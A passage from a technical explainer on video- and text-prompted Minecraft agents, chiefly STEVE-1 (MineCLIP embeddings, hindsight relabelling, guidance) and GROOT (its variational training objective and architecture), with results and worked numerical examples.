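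On tasks that required skills absent from its training, HOST averaged 62%. The best of the other video-prompted methods reached 19% with the same pairs and the same underlying network, so pairing can't account for the difference. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the way HOST uses the video. The best policy further trained on 50 robot demonstrations of each task reached 56%. Collecting those demonstrations and training on them took more than four hours per task with some methods, while HOST needed an average of 29 seconds to acquire a skill.

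The best language-prompted policies reached only 17% without further training, so video did better than language here, the reverse of BC-Z's result. The kind of task may explain part of the difference. Most of BC-Z's held-out tasks combined familiar actions with different objects, which a short phrase can specify, while HOST's tasks called for unfamiliar movements, which a video can show. The two projects also used different robots and networks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at the robotics company X Square Robot, ran the HOST tests themselves, with 20 attempts per task, and had to rebuild one of the competing methods because its code wasn't public.

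## STEVE-1: a sixteen-frame clip of the outcome

In HOST's tests, video had the advantage for movements that are hard to put into words. STEVE-1, which Lifshitz and colleagues built in 2023, uses much shorter clips, mostly to specify an outcome. Each clip shows 0.8 seconds of what the agent should end up doing and almost nothing of how to get there. MineCLIP, a network that other researchers had already trained, converts the clip into a list of 512 numbers, which the agent receives.

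### MineCLIP

In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube, totaling 33 years of footage, along with their transcripts. They searched the transcripts for the names of things in the game and extracted 640,000 clips of 8 to 16 seconds, each paired with the words spoken around that time. They trained MineCLIP on these pairs to embed clips and sentences in the same space.

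The training is contrastive, which means that the network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. In its usual form, the loss for clip $i$ in a batch of $n$ pairs is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot w_i/\eta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(v_i\cdot w_j/\eta)},$$

where $v_i$ is the clip's embedding, $w_i$ is the embedding of its own transcript, the other $w_j$ belong to other clips, and $\eta$ is a scaling factor. The loss falls as the clip moves closer to its own words and further from everyone else's. Clips of people chopping trees should therefore end up near the words "chop a tree", and near each other, even if they show different forests. The pairs are noisy, though. Lenzen, Raut and Melnik (2024), in *STEVE-Audio*, point out that players also say things like "please like this video" while they play.

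MineCLIP takes 16 frames, turns each into 512 numbers and combines these into a single embedding. One version averages them, so a clip would get the same embedding if it were played backwards. Another uses attention layers, which preserve some of the order. Lenzen and colleagues used that version when they extended STEVE-1.

Each clip in MineCLIP's training data had 16 frames spread over 8 to 16 seconds, so the frames were half a second to a second apart. STEVE-1 uses 16 consecutive frames, a twentieth of a second apart, so its clips show much less action.

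Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP as a reward function, which gave their agent more reward when its latest 16 frames better matched a sentence describing the task. With this reward and a bonus for success, the agent learned to hunt cows, succeeding in 83.5% of attempts. But an agent trained on 12 other tasks hunted pigs successfully in only 1.3% of attempts, and further training on pig hunting raised this to 46%. STEVE-1 instead takes the MineCLIP embedding as an input, so the user can change the task without more training.

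### Packed hindsight relabelling

Training the policy to follow a goal embedding requires recordings in which every step is labelled with a goal. The recordings of players had no such labels, so Lifshitz and colleagues used hindsight relabelling, which treats whatever a player later reached as the goal they had been pursuing.

The best-known form of relabelling is Hindsight Experience Replay, a reinforcement learning method from 2017. If an agent sets out for one place and ends up in another, the attempt failed, but it still shows how to get to the second place. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that relabelling is valid because the goal an agent has been given doesn't affect how the world responds to its actions. Lynch and colleagues similarly used the last state of each window of play as that window's goal.

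For STEVE-1, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take a stretch of 640 steps, or 32 seconds, from a recording.
2. Jump ahead by a random number of steps between 15 and 200 and mark that moment. Keep jumping and marking until the stretch ends.
3. Compute the MineCLIP embedding of the 16 frames leading up to each mark.
4. Give that embedding, as the goal, to every step since the previous mark.

Suppose the marks fall at steps 120 and 165. Steps 1 to 120 are labeled with the embedding of frames 105 to 120, and steps 121 to 165 with the embedding of frames 150 to 165. If the player was chopping a trunk at step 120, the walk to the tree becomes part of an example of how to reach a tree-chopping scene. The method is called "packed" because each stretch contains several goals, about six on average. The policy is therefore trained to switch goals during play, which it has to do when a user supplies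 a new clip.

STEVE-1 makes only a small change to VPT itself. VPT's image network turns each frame into a list of numbers $x_t$, and STEVE-1 replaces this with $x_t + Wz_t + b$, where $z_t$ is the goal embedding and $W$ and $b$ are learned. The researchers then fine-tuned VPT on the relabelled recordings by behaviour cloning.

STEVE-1 chose the marks at random because this was simple and covered a wide variety of goals. Many marks must fall on moments when the player had achieved nothing in particular. Raising the maximum jump between marks to 300 or 400 steps made the agent worse, probably because what a player does 20 seconds before a mark often has little to do with what happens at the mark.

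STEVE-1 also follows some clips very literally. When a clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. This fits the training data, since stretches of gameplay labelled with such a clip would have ended with the block intact. But a person who supplied that clip would almost certainly want the block broken.

### Data, cost and text instructions

The fine-tuning data contained 54 million frames, or about 750 hours. OpenAI's contractors recorded 39 million of these while building houses or trying to make a diamond pickaxe. Lifshitz and colleagues generated the other 15 million by letting versions of VPT play. They switched between versions at random and sometimes spun the agent around so that the recordings would include sudden changes of task.

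The researchers put the computing cost at $60, the May 2023 price of renting a machine with eight graphics processors for 12 hours. This doesn't include training MineCLIP or VPT, and they estimate that the fine-tuning added only about 1% to the computation already used. Most of the agent's ability seems to come from that earlier training. When they trained the same network from random weights, it learned to collect dirt but couldn't find and chop down trees. The best starting point was a VPT model already trained with reinforcement learning, even though that training had narrowed what VPT did by itself.

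MineCLIP's embedding of a clip can go straight to the policy, but a sentence's embedding needs another step because the policy was trained only with clip embeddings as goals. The researchers trained a small network, called the prior, to turn a sentence's embedding into a plausible clip embedding. For training data, they labelled about 2,000 clips by hand, totalling 27 minutes of play. They then added 8,000 instructions written by GPT-3.5 and used MineCLIP to find the five closest clips for each of the 10,000 instructions. Many of these clips showed blocks that were only partly broken, so the researchers used footage from eight steps later, when the block was more likely to break.

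The prior needs few examples because MineCLIP already handles most of the language. After the prior was retrained without any instructions containing "dirt" or "dig", the agent could still dig holes and collect dirt when told to.

### Guidance

Even with a goal, the policy often did what VPT would have done anyway. To counter this, the researchers borrowed a technique from image generation that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. It requires a single network that can work with or without a goal, so during training the researchers withheld the goal embedding 10% of the time. When the agent plays, the network computes its scores for the possible actions (the logits) both ways, and combines them:

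$$\text{logits}=(1+\lambda)\,f(o,z)-\lambda\,f(o).$$

Here $f(o,z)$ is the score with the goal, $f(o)$ is the score without it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. At $\lambda=0$ the policy uses only its scores with the goal.

Take an invented case with two actions, where the clip shows digging:

| | Dig | Walk | Probability of digging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the goal | 0.8 | 1.5 | 33% |
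| With the goal | 1.0 | 1.4 | 40% |
| Guided, $\lambda=6$ | 7 × 1.0 − 6 × 0.8 = 2.2 | 7 × 1.4 − 6 × 1.5 = 0.8 | 80% |

The last column comes from the softmax function, which for two actions gives $e^{\text{dig}}/(e^{\text{dig}}+e^{\text{walk}})$. The goal alone makes digging only slightly more likely, so the agent would still usually walk. Guidance multiplies that small shift until digging is more likely than walking.

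In terms of probabilities, guidance multiplies each action's probability by

$$\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid o,z)}{\pi(a\mid o)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

and rescales the results to add up to one. An action gains if the goal made it relatively more likely, however unlikely it still is. Add a third action to the example, placing a torch, with a score of −2 with the goal and −3 without it. Its probability with the goal is only 2%, but at $\lambda=6$ its score becomes 4 and its probability 83%. A small error in the scores of a rare action can therefore take over the agent's behaviour, which may be one reason why too much guidance is harmful.

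Lifshitz and colleagues found that performance peaked at a $\lambda$ of about 5 to 7 and declined at higher values. With the best setting for each task, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt, 15 times as much wood and 23 times as many seeds as it did without guidance. It travelled only 1.7 times as far, probably because VPT already tends to run around and explore.

### Results with clips

The main evaluation covers 11 short tasks: digging, getting dirt, looking at the sky, breaking leaves, chopping wood, collecting seeds, breaking a flower, exploring, swimming, going underwater and opening the inventory. For each task, Lifshitz and colleagues used MineCLIP to find candidate clips in their gameplay data and picked one that showed the task clearly. They ran the agent with each clip in ten worlds, for two and a half minutes per world. The clips came from the recordings used in training,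 so the evaluation doesn't test how well the agent handles a new user's recording.

The researchers scored each attempt by how close any part of it came to the goal clip in MineCLIP's space. For 9 of the 11 tasks, the agent came closest when given that task's own clip. In the other two, it confused digging with getting dirt, and swimming with going underwater. The frames in each pair look much alike. For example, 0.8 seconds of digging doesn't show whether the player wants a hole or dirt.

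This scoring is somewhat circular, because the same network supplies the goal and scores the result. The researchers therefore also watched the videos and recorded whether the agent had done each task, which they acknowledge is a subjective judgement. The matching clip gave the highest success rate except in three cases, in which the agent broke wood more than leaves, explored more than it swam, and swam more than it went underwater.

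Counts of collected items are harder to dispute. The agent collected more of an item when given the relevant clip than when given other clips, and more than VPT did without a goal. An unrelated clip could also suppress VPT's usual behavior. For example, an agent prompted to break a flower collected fewer logs than VPT did without a goal.

The agent sometimes followed the clip too loosely. After a clip of someone punching a cow, it might run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch that. Lifshitz and colleagues attribute this to MineCLIP's embeddings and note that it can be useful when there are no cows around. An agent trained on less data often looked up and punched the air when asked to look up and punch a tree for wood.

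Longer tasks needed more than one clip. When the researchers gave STEVE-1 a tower-building clip from the start, it almost never built a tower. When they gave it a dirt-gathering clip and then the tower clip, for 75 seconds each, it succeeded half the time. Giving it a wood-chopping clip and then a plank-making clip worked 70% of the time. In the abstract, they write that the agent "robustly" completes 12 of 13 tasks, a total that includes the tower and plank tasks.

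With more training, the agent sometimes gathered logs and built a small tower when given only the tower clip. The researchers suspect it chose logs because the tower in the clip was made of them. The agent seems to have treated the material as part of the goal, though whoever picked the clip may not have cared about it.

### Results with text

With suitably worded instructions, STEVE-1 did much better than VPT had, either without a prompt or with the captions that Baker and colleagues tried:

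| | Compared with VPT without a prompt | Compared with VPT given text |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected | 75× | 3.3× |
| Wood collected | 4.9× | 4.4× |
| Seeds collected | 22× | 8.1× |
| Distance travelled | 4.3× | 2.2× |

The text version of VPT had five minutes per attempt, twice as long as STEVE-1 had. The wording of the prompt made a large difference to STEVE-1's results. "Get dirt" produced 9.2 blocks of dirt on average, while "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt" produced 26.7. *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar problem with prompts about animals, in tests that ran STEVE-1 in a different simulator. "Kill a" followed by the animal's name worked best, and "hunt a" didn't work at all.

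Lifshitz and colleagues often got better results from clips than from text. They suggest that the prior loses some of a sentence's meaning and that a clip specifies the behaviour more precisely.

### Later tests of the clips

Lenzen and colleagues added a third kind of prompt, sound. They trained a network to turn a recording, such as the sound of digging, into a MineCLIP clip embedding, and gave it to the unchanged STEVE-1 policy. They compared sound, text and clips on six collecting tasks, with ten two-minute attempts each, but made little effort to find the best prompts. With sound, the agent collected 7.25 times as much dirt, 6.4 times as much wood, 5.1 times as much sand and 1.6 times as many leaves as with clips. Clips did slightly better for seeds and cobblestone.

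The policy was the same each time, so the difference must come from the goal embeddings. The policy could collect far more dirt than it did when given the clip. The researchers think sound does well because it matches video more closely than captions do, but this can't explain why sound beat video. The sound network learned from many clips, so it may produce an embedding of typical digging, without the scenery and camera movements of one particular clip.

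Their ratios also imply that the agent collected far more sand, seeds and leaves when prompted with clips than with text, but less than a third as much wood. Sound prompts had an obvious weakness because placing dirt sounds much like digging it, and the sound-prompted agent did poorly on placing tasks.

*Attacca* (Seo and Yoon, 2026) sets much harder tests, in which the target starts out of view among other kinds of objects. Seo and Yoon first trained STEVE-1 further on their own demonstrations of players searching for targets. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent completed the task without mistakes such as breaking the wrong kind of block or killing the wrong animal. With clips, STEVE-1 succeeded in 2% of mining attempts, 4% of hunting attempts and none of the placing attempts. It did about as badly with text, at 0.5%, 5.5% and zero. Seo and Yoon's own agent, which gets a picture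 with the target marked, succeeded in 39% to 47.5% of attempts.

They blame STEVE-1's weak grasp of which object the goal refers to, which fits with the cow that could be any animal. Training on goals at most ten seconds away may also prepare it poorly for a long search. In a separate test whose first target was an oak log, STEVE-1 got the log in 58% of attempts with a clip and 16% with text, whereas Lenzen and colleagues' ratios imply that text works better for wood. The prompts, training and scoring all differed, so neither result shows whether clips are better than text for wood. Only 2% of attempts went on to reach the next target, diamond ore, with either kind of prompt.

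### What the outcome leaves out

Cai and colleagues tested GROOT on a task that involves digging three blocks down and then filling in the space above. The last 16 frames of a demonstration, or 0.8 seconds, would show the player placing a block overhead, but not how deep the player had dug or that the digging came first. Demonstrations of digging one block and digging five could end with nearly the same frames, and STEVE-1 would then receive nearly the same goal. Guidance wouldn't help, because it can only amplify information that is already in the embedding.

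The clip shows a little of how the task was done, such as which tool the player held. The policy fills in everything earlier from what recorded players tended to do in the ten seconds before similar frames. If those players reached the outcome in several ways, the policy learns a mixture of them, and the user can't choose between them with a clip that shows only the end. Chaining clips lets the user set the order of the main steps, but the user has to work out those steps and decide when to switch clips.

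None of this matters much for common tasks. Cai and colleagues found that STEVE-1 with clips did better than GROOT at crafting, which they attribute to how common such tasks are in the recordings. A player who ends up with a crafting table has nearly always made it the same way. The final moments of the snow golem clip would show the pumpkin going on and the golem appearing. But players rarely build snow golems in the recordings, so the policy would have few examples from which to infer that two blocks of snow are placed first.

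## GROOT: how a 128-frame clip becomes a goal

STEVE-1 gets its goal embeddings from MineCLIP, which learned from what players say while they play. GROOT has to learn its own embeddings from recordings with no words attached. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a player stands in a field, holding an axe and facing a tree. Some players in this position chop the tree, and others walk past it to explore.

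Predicting the rest of the recording requires knowing how the game responds to each action, for instance that a trunk cracks when a player keeps hitting it. These rules are the game's dynamics, and they are the same in every recording. Prediction also requires knowing whether this player is going to chop the trunk or walk past it. Nobody has labelled the recording with that information, so a program that learns to predict the coming frames well has to find some way to represent it. The researchers call this the goal.

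If players chop and walk past equally often, the choice carries one bit of information. The formulas below use natural logarithms, so they measure information in nats, and one bit is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The example is small enough to check each step of the method against this number.

### From predicting frames to predicting actions

Call the frames of a recording $o_1$ to $o_T$, with $T = 128$, and suppose the program has seen the first $t$ of them. Training should make the frames that really came next as probable as possible, which means raising

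$$\log p(o_{t+1:T}\mid o_{1:t}).$$

A program that models the game perfectly but has no information about what the player will do gives each continuation a probability of 0.5, so its score is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$.

The next step is to write the goal $g$ into the formula. The probability of the coming frames is the sum, over all possible goals, of how likely the goal is and how well it predicts those frames:

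$$p(o_{t+1:T}\mid o_{1:t}) = \sum_g p(g\mid o_{1:t})\; p(o_{t+1:T}\mid o_{1:t}, g).$$

With two goals this is easy to add up. GROOT's goals are long lists of numbers, however, and almost all of the possible lists would be useless for explaining any given recording. The researchers therefore train an encoder that takes in the whole recording, including the part to be predicted, and outputs a distribution over goals that fit it, $q(g\mid o_{1:T})$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the value unchanged but turns the sum into an average over the encoder's goals:

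$$\log p(o_{t+1:T}\mid o_{1:t}) = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{g\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(g\mid o_{1:t})\; p(o_{t+1:T}\mid o_{1:t}, g)}{q(g\mid o_{1:T})}\right].$$

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. For the numbers 1 and 4, the logarithm of the average is 0.92 and the average of the logarithms is 0.69. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives a lower bound:

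$$\log p(o_{t+1:T}\mid o_{1:t}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{g\sim q}\big[\log p(o_{t+1:T}\mid o_{1:t}, g)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(g\mid o_{1:T})\,\|\,p(g\mid o_{1:t})\big).$$

The first part measures how well the coming frames can be predicted once the goal is known. The second, the KL term, measures how far the encoder's distribution differs from the prior, $p(g\mid o_{1:t})$. The prior comes from another network, which predicts the goal from the early frames alone. This arrangement is a variational autoencoder, a 2013 method for learning compact descriptions of data.

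In the tree example, the encoder's input shows the player starting to chop, so the encoder assigns that goal a probability of 1. Given the goal, the coming frames also have a probability of 1, so the first part of the bound is 0. The prior gave the goal a probability of 0.5, so the KL term is $\log(1/0.5) = 0.69$. The bound is therefore $0 - 0.69 = -0.69$, which equals the true value.

So far the method would require GROOT to predict pictures, down to the clouds and the grass. In their conference slides, Cai and colleagues write that they want "a policy instead of a video generator". A player's goal affects the picture only through the player's actions, because the game responds to the keys and not to what the player has in mind. The probability of the coming frames can therefore be split, step by step, into what the player does and what the game does in response:

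$$p(o_{t+1:T}\mid o_{1:t}, g) = \prod_{\tau=t}^{T-1}\;\sum_{a} \pi(a\mid o_{1:\tau}, g)\; p(o_{\tau+1}\mid o_{1:\tau}, a).$$

The first factor is the policy, which GROOT has to learn. The second is the dynamics, and Minecraft itself supplies those whenever the agent plays. To get them out of the formula, the researchers use Bayes' rule:

$$p(o_{\tau+1}\mid o_{1:\tau}, a) = \frac{p_{\text{IDM}}(a\mid o_{1:\tau+1})\; p(o_{\tau+1}\mid o_{1:\tau})}{p(a\mid o_{1:\tau})}.$$

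Here $p_{\text{IDM}}$ is an inverse dynamics model like VPT's. Applying Jensen's inequality again gives

$$\log \sum_a \pi(a\mid o_{1:\tau}, g)\; p(o_{\tau+1}\mid o_{1:\tau}, a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_{\text{IDM}}}\big[\log \pi(a\mid o_{1:\tau}, g) + C\big].$$

The term $C$ depends on how predictable the next frame is and how common the action is across the recordings. Neither depends on the goal or on GROOT's policy, so training can leave $C$ out. If the frames determine the player's action with certainty, this step loses nothing.

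What remains is behaviour cloning with a goal as an extra input. Turned into a loss to be minimised, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{g\sim q}\!\left[\sum_{\tau} -\log \pi(a_\tau\mid o_{1:\tau}, g)\right] + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(g\mid o_{1:T})\,\|\,p(g\mid o_{1:t})\big),$$

with a weight of 1 on the cloning part and $\lambda_{\text{KL}} = 0.01$ on the KL term. Because both parts depend on the encoder, training shapes the goal embeddings and the policy together.

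The derivation explains why nobody has to label the goals. It also allows training on web video, with an inverse dynamics model inferring the actions. GROOT didn't need to infer actions because all its training data came from OpenAI's contractors, whose key presses were recorded.

### The price of a goal

The weight of 0.01 makes a large difference. Suppose the only hard-to-predict part of the player's actions is whether they chop or walk past. The encoder can either put this choice into the goal embedding or leave it out. If it leaves it out, the policy has to guess once, which adds 0.69 nats to the loss. After that, the frames show which option the player chose.

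| | Cloning loss | KL | Total with weight 1 | Total with weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice in the embedding | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| Choice left out | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With a weight of 1, as in the derivation, the total loss is the same whether or not the agent uses its goal. This risks posterior collapse, in which the policy ignores the embedding. A weight of 0.01 strongly favours storing the choice in the embedding, but the loss is then no longer a true bound on the probability of the frames.

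The effective weight may not have been that low. The conference version of the paper by Cai and colleagues sums the cloning loss over all steps, as above, but the preprint divides it by $T$ without dividing the KL term. Under the preprint's formula, a KL weight of 0.01 is equivalent to a weight of at least 1.28 with the summed loss, and leaving the choice out in the tree example would give a slightly lower total loss. The published settings list the 0.01 but don't specify which formula it belongs to.

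GROOT's goals aren't two labelled options, of course. For each number in the embedding, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread (a standard deviation), which together define a bell curve, and the prior does the same. If the encoder's curve has mean $\mu_q$ and spread $\sigma_q$, and the prior's has $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$, the KL for that number is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q} + \frac{\sigma_q^2 + (\mu_q-\mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac12.$$

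Suppose that after the early frames the prior is $N(0, 1)$, a curve centred on 0 with a spread of 1. The encoder has seen the whole recording and outputs $N(1, 0.5^2)$. The KL is then $\ln 2 + 1.25/2 - 0.5 = 0.82$ nats, or a little over one bit. Other cases follow from the same formula:

| Encoder | Prior | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| $N(0, 1)$ | $N(0, 1)$ | 0 |
| $N(0, 0.5^2)$ | $N(0, 1)$ | 0.32 |
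| $N(1, 0.5^2)$ | $N(0, 1)$ | 0.82 |
| $N(1, 0.1^2)$ | $N(0, 1)$ | 2.31 |
| $N(1, 0.5^2)$ | $N(0.8, 0.6^2)$ | 0.09 |

Narrowing the spread from 0.5 to 0.1 adds about 1.5 nats to the penalty, even though the mean stays the same. The encoder's output in the last row is the same as in the third, but the penalty almost disappears because the prior's prediction is close to that output. For example, if the player is already swinging the axe in the early frames, the prior can predict that the goal is chopping.

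The last row also shows a gap in what the KL term does. An ideal embedding of the snow golem clip would leave out the biome, but the term barely penalizes the encoder for storing it, because the biome is visible from the first frame and the prior can guess it. The term penalizes information the prior can't predict, and scenery is usually predictable. If anything keeps scenery out of the embedding, it is that the policy already sees it and gains nothing from receiving it twice.

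Lynch and colleagues used a similar term in their work on robot play, but their prior was given both the starting and final states, so the latent plan only had to encode how the person got from one to the other. GROOT's prior is given only the beginning, so its embedding has to encode both what the person was trying to do and how they did it.

### From frames to an embedding

At run time, the snow golem clip enters GROOT as 128 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. EfficientNet-B0, an existing image-recognition network, processes each frame separately and outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 1,280 numbers in each cell. Each cell corresponds to a patch of roughly 32 by 32 pixels. GROOT's training started with a version of this network that had already been trained on images, so the description of GROOT as trained from scratch applies only to the stages after it.

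A small transformer then reduces each frame's 49 cells to a single list of 1,024 numbers. In its attention layers, each item in a sequence gathers information from the others as a weighted average, with weights based on how well the items match. GROOT adds a fiftieth item that doesn't correspond to any part of the picture, and keeps only the output for that item. Through training, the item can come to gather whatever matters in the frame, whether that is a tree in the middle or a pumpkin in the inventory bar.

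The second transformer has eight layers and works across time. It takes in all 128 frame lists at once, along with one more item, the summary token. It is non-causal, so information can flow from later frames to earlier ones as well as forwards. For example, the frame in which the golem appears can influence how the network processes the frame in which the player picked up the snow. This is possible because the reference clip is complete before the agent starts. A policy can't work this way because it has to act before the later frames exist.

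Only the output for the summary token survives. Two further layers turn it into the means $\mu$ and the spreads $\sigma$ from the previous section. In training, GROOT draws the goal at random from the resulting curves,

$$g = \mu + \sigma\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,1),$$

separately for each number. Writing the draw this way, with the randomness in $\epsilon$, lets the training signal pass back through $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to the encoder. The noise also affects the shape of the goal space. The policy never gets exactly the same goal twice for one recording, so it has to behave sensibly for a whole neighbourhood of embeddings. If two recordings need different actions, the encoder has to place them far enough apart that the noise doesn't mix them up.

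GROOT compresses the clip's 128 frames, which contain about 19 million colour values, into one embedding, and this is the only information the policy gets about the clip. When the researchers used three summary tokens instead of one, the agent did worse on most tasks. They suggest that this may be because the larger goal space generalises less well.

The encoder receives frames and no actions, so a GROOT user needs only the video, unlike with UniTeam's search method.

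### The policy

The policy uses the same image features as the encoder, 1,024 numbers for each frame the agent sees, and adds the agent's previous action to them. The team found that including the previous action sped up training and made the agent's movements smoother, especially since the policy started from random weights. The features then pass through four identical blocks.

Each block has two parts. The first brings in the goal through cross-attention, which is attention in which one sequence gathers information from another. This design comes from Flamingo, a 2022 model that answers questions about images. The second part is a Transformer-XL layer, also used in VPT, which combines information from the current frame with stored results from earlier ones. Its attention is causal, so the policy cannot use future frames. After the last block, the network scores each combination of keys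 and each of the 121 mouse movements, and the agent samples its action using these scores.

GROOT argues that cross-attention is necessary because it lets the policy check how far the task has got and then do what remains. An agent building the golem, for example, would look in the goal for what follows two blocks of snow. But the layer can't do this with one summary token, at least as the paper writes it. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a single token always gets the full weight, whatever the agent has done so far. The cross-attention then outputs the same transformed copy of the goal at every step, much as STEVE-1 adds its embedding to the image features.

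GROOT could still track its progress. The goal enters each of the four blocks, where later layers can combine it with the agent's memory of the last few seconds, and any tracking would have to happen in those layers. The later implementation that CraftJarvis documents supports this, because it omits the cross-attention and joins the goal to the image features before they enter the policy.

That implementation also differs from the paper in size. Its figures below are defaults, which a user can change:

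| | Paper | Later implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per training segment | 128 | 128 |
| Numbers in each internal list | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Encoder layers across time | 8 | 2 |
| Policy blocks or layers | 4 | 2 |
| Steps in the policy's memory | 128 or 256 | 128 |
| What the prior sees | The early frames | The first frame only |

The paper gives the policy's memory as 128 steps in its text but 256 in its list of settings, which would be 6.4 or 12.8 seconds of play. The shorter figure matters for tasks with several stages. If the agent needs more than 6.4 seconds to find the pumpkin, its first block of snow may have dropped out of the first layer's memory. Stacked layers can still pass along some older information, and the agent may still see the snow in front of it.

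### Cutting up the recordings

GROOT is trained on the contractor recordings, cut into segments of 128 frames. The cuts fall at fixed intervals regardless of what the player was doing, so a segment can begin with the player halfway through chopping down a tree and end in the crafting menu. The recordings also include a log of events such as picking up an item or breaking a block, but the team did not use it for training.

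About 2,000 hours of play gives roughly 1.1 million 128-frame segments. Cai and colleagues also report 1.6 billion frames, which would give 12.5 million segments but doesn't match the hours.

Each update to the weights uses 128 segments, or about 14 minutes of play. Training ran on eight graphics processors, compared with 720 for VPT's main policy. For each segment, the procedure is as follows:

1. The encoder takes in all 128 frames and outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the embedding.
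2. The prior does the same from the early frames.
3. GROOT draws a goal from the encoder's curves.
4. The policy goes through the segment frame by frame with that goal and gives a probability to every possible action.
5. The loss adds up how improbable the policy found the player's real actions, plus the weighted KL between the encoder and the prior.

The segment length also limits what a goal can be. Breaking a log takes three seconds, so 6.4 seconds is enough for two logs if the player is already at the tree. But a house took players in the BASALT recordings six and a half minutes on average, or about 60 segments. A segment from a house-building recording teaches GROOT what building part of a wall looks like, but the reason for building it may be far outside the segment. The researchers say they fixed the length because of limited computing resources.

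### Giving GROOT a clip

GROOT does not use the prior after training. The encoder processes the reference clip once, and the agent takes the means $\mu$ as its goal instead of drawing at random, so the same clip always gives the same embedding. At each step, the agent computes action scores from the current frame, its memory and the goal, then samples an action and sends it to the game.

The goal stays the same at every step until the user supplies another clip. In training, the embedding described exactly the 6.4 seconds that the policy had to reproduce, but an agent in use may play for a minute or more. The loss does not cover what to do after finishing the task in the clip. After building one golem, GROOT still has the golem embedding as its goal and no signal to stop.

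The team also noticed that on some tasks, such as making obsidian by pouring water and lava together, GROOT mixed the task with travelling around. They think training introduced this problem. An agent could easily pick up the habit from players who spend much of their time walking.

The researchers corrected it with a version of STEVE-1's guidance. GROOT always has a goal in training, so it has no goal-free scores to subtract. Instead, they recorded 128 frames of a player travelling freely and used that clip as a second goal. At each step, they computed the scores twice from the same observations, once with each clip. They then multiplied the task scores by $1+\lambda$ and subtracted $\lambda$ times the travelling scores, where $\lambda$ was about 1.5.

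In an invented example, an agent holding a snow block can either place it or walk on. With the golem clip, placing scores 1.0 and walking 1.2, so the agent places the block 45% of the time. With the travelling clip, placing scores −0.5 and walking 1.6. The corrected scores are $2.5 \times 1.0 - 1.5 \times (-0.5) = 3.25$ for placing and $2.5 \times 1.2 - 1.5 \times 1.6 = 0.6$ for walking, so the agent now places the block 93% of the time.

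The correction helped with obsidian, the snow golem and two other tasks. But it doubles the computation at every step, and it lowers the score of any action the travelling clip encourages, even when the task needs that action, such as walking to find a tree to chop. The researchers write that $\lambda$ still has to be tuned in practice, and that removing the habit from training would be better.

GROOT's value of 1.5 is much lower than the roughly 6.5 its paper gives for STEVE-1. The paper suggests that VPT, which STEVE-1 builds on, learned a blurred mixture of behaviours because it never received a goal, and so needs a strong push to produce any one of them. However, the two values aren't on quite the same scale. STEVE-1 subtracts what the agent would do with no goal, while GROOT subtracts what it would do given a clip of pure travelling, which may differ more from the task than the no-goal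 behaviour does.

### One recording in training, two in use

During training, the clip given to the encoder and the actions the policy must reproduce come from the same recording. In use, the clip never comes from the agent's own episode. The golem clip, for example, was recorded in a different world from the one the agent is in. CraftJarvis's implementation handles both cases by checking whether the user has supplied a reference video. If so, the program encodes that video, and otherwise it encodes the input sequence itself.

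As with Lynch and colleagues' play recordings, nobody has to find pairs, but nothing in training pushes incidental details out of the embedding. If half of the players chop a tree, a quarter pass it on the left and a quarter pass it on the right, the full choice carries 1.04 nats, compared with 0.69 for the choice between chopping and passing. Storing the side improves the policy's predictions just as storing the decision to pass does, and each nat adds the same amount to the KL term. A person who supplies a clip of someone exploring probably doesn't care on which side the player passed the tree, and in another world there may be a lake on the left.

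In the extreme case, the embedding would store the player's whole sequence of movements, a failure called mechanical imitation. With a weight of 0.01 on the summed loss, storing a detail lowers the loss if each nat stored improves the predictions by more than 0.01 nats. With the preprint's formula, each nat stored would have to improve them by at least 1.28 nats. The embedding could therefore store many incidental movements under the first weighting but little of anything under the second, so the uncertainty about the weight matters here too.

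In training, the policy's surroundings also always match the clip its goal embedding came from. When the clip shows someone chopping in a forest, the policy is in that same forest, so the training loss won't reveal if the embedding has encoded some of the forest along with the chopping. The problem would appear only when a user gives the policy that clip somewhere else, such as on a plain.

Training may still favor embeddings that carry over to other worlds, because the policy has to serve over a million segments with one set of weights, and players chop trees in all kinds of places. An embedding that means "chop what is in front of you" can be reused in every forest, while one that records each turn of the mouse is useful for only a single segment and needs precision that the KL term penalizes. But this argument relies on what networks tend to learn, and the derivation doesn't guarantee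 it. The loss doesn't involve a second world, so finding out whether an embedding carries over requires testing the agent in one.

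## How well clips steered GROOT in tests

Cai and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 with a benchmark of their own, Minecraft SkillForge, which has 30 tasks in six groups:

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Collect | Gather dirt, grass, wood, seagrass, and wool from a dyed sheep |
| Explore | Run, climb a mountain, mine horizontally, travel by boat, open a chest in a villager's house |
| Craft | Make a crafting table, make ladders, enchant a sword, smelt food, cut stone |
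| Tool | Shoot a bow, set trees on fire, lead animals, carve a pumpkin, fly with a trident |
| Survive | Hunt animals, fight spiders, block zombies with a shield, plant wheat, sleep in a bed |
| Build | Build a pillar, dig three down and fill one up, build an archway, make obsidian, build a snow golem |

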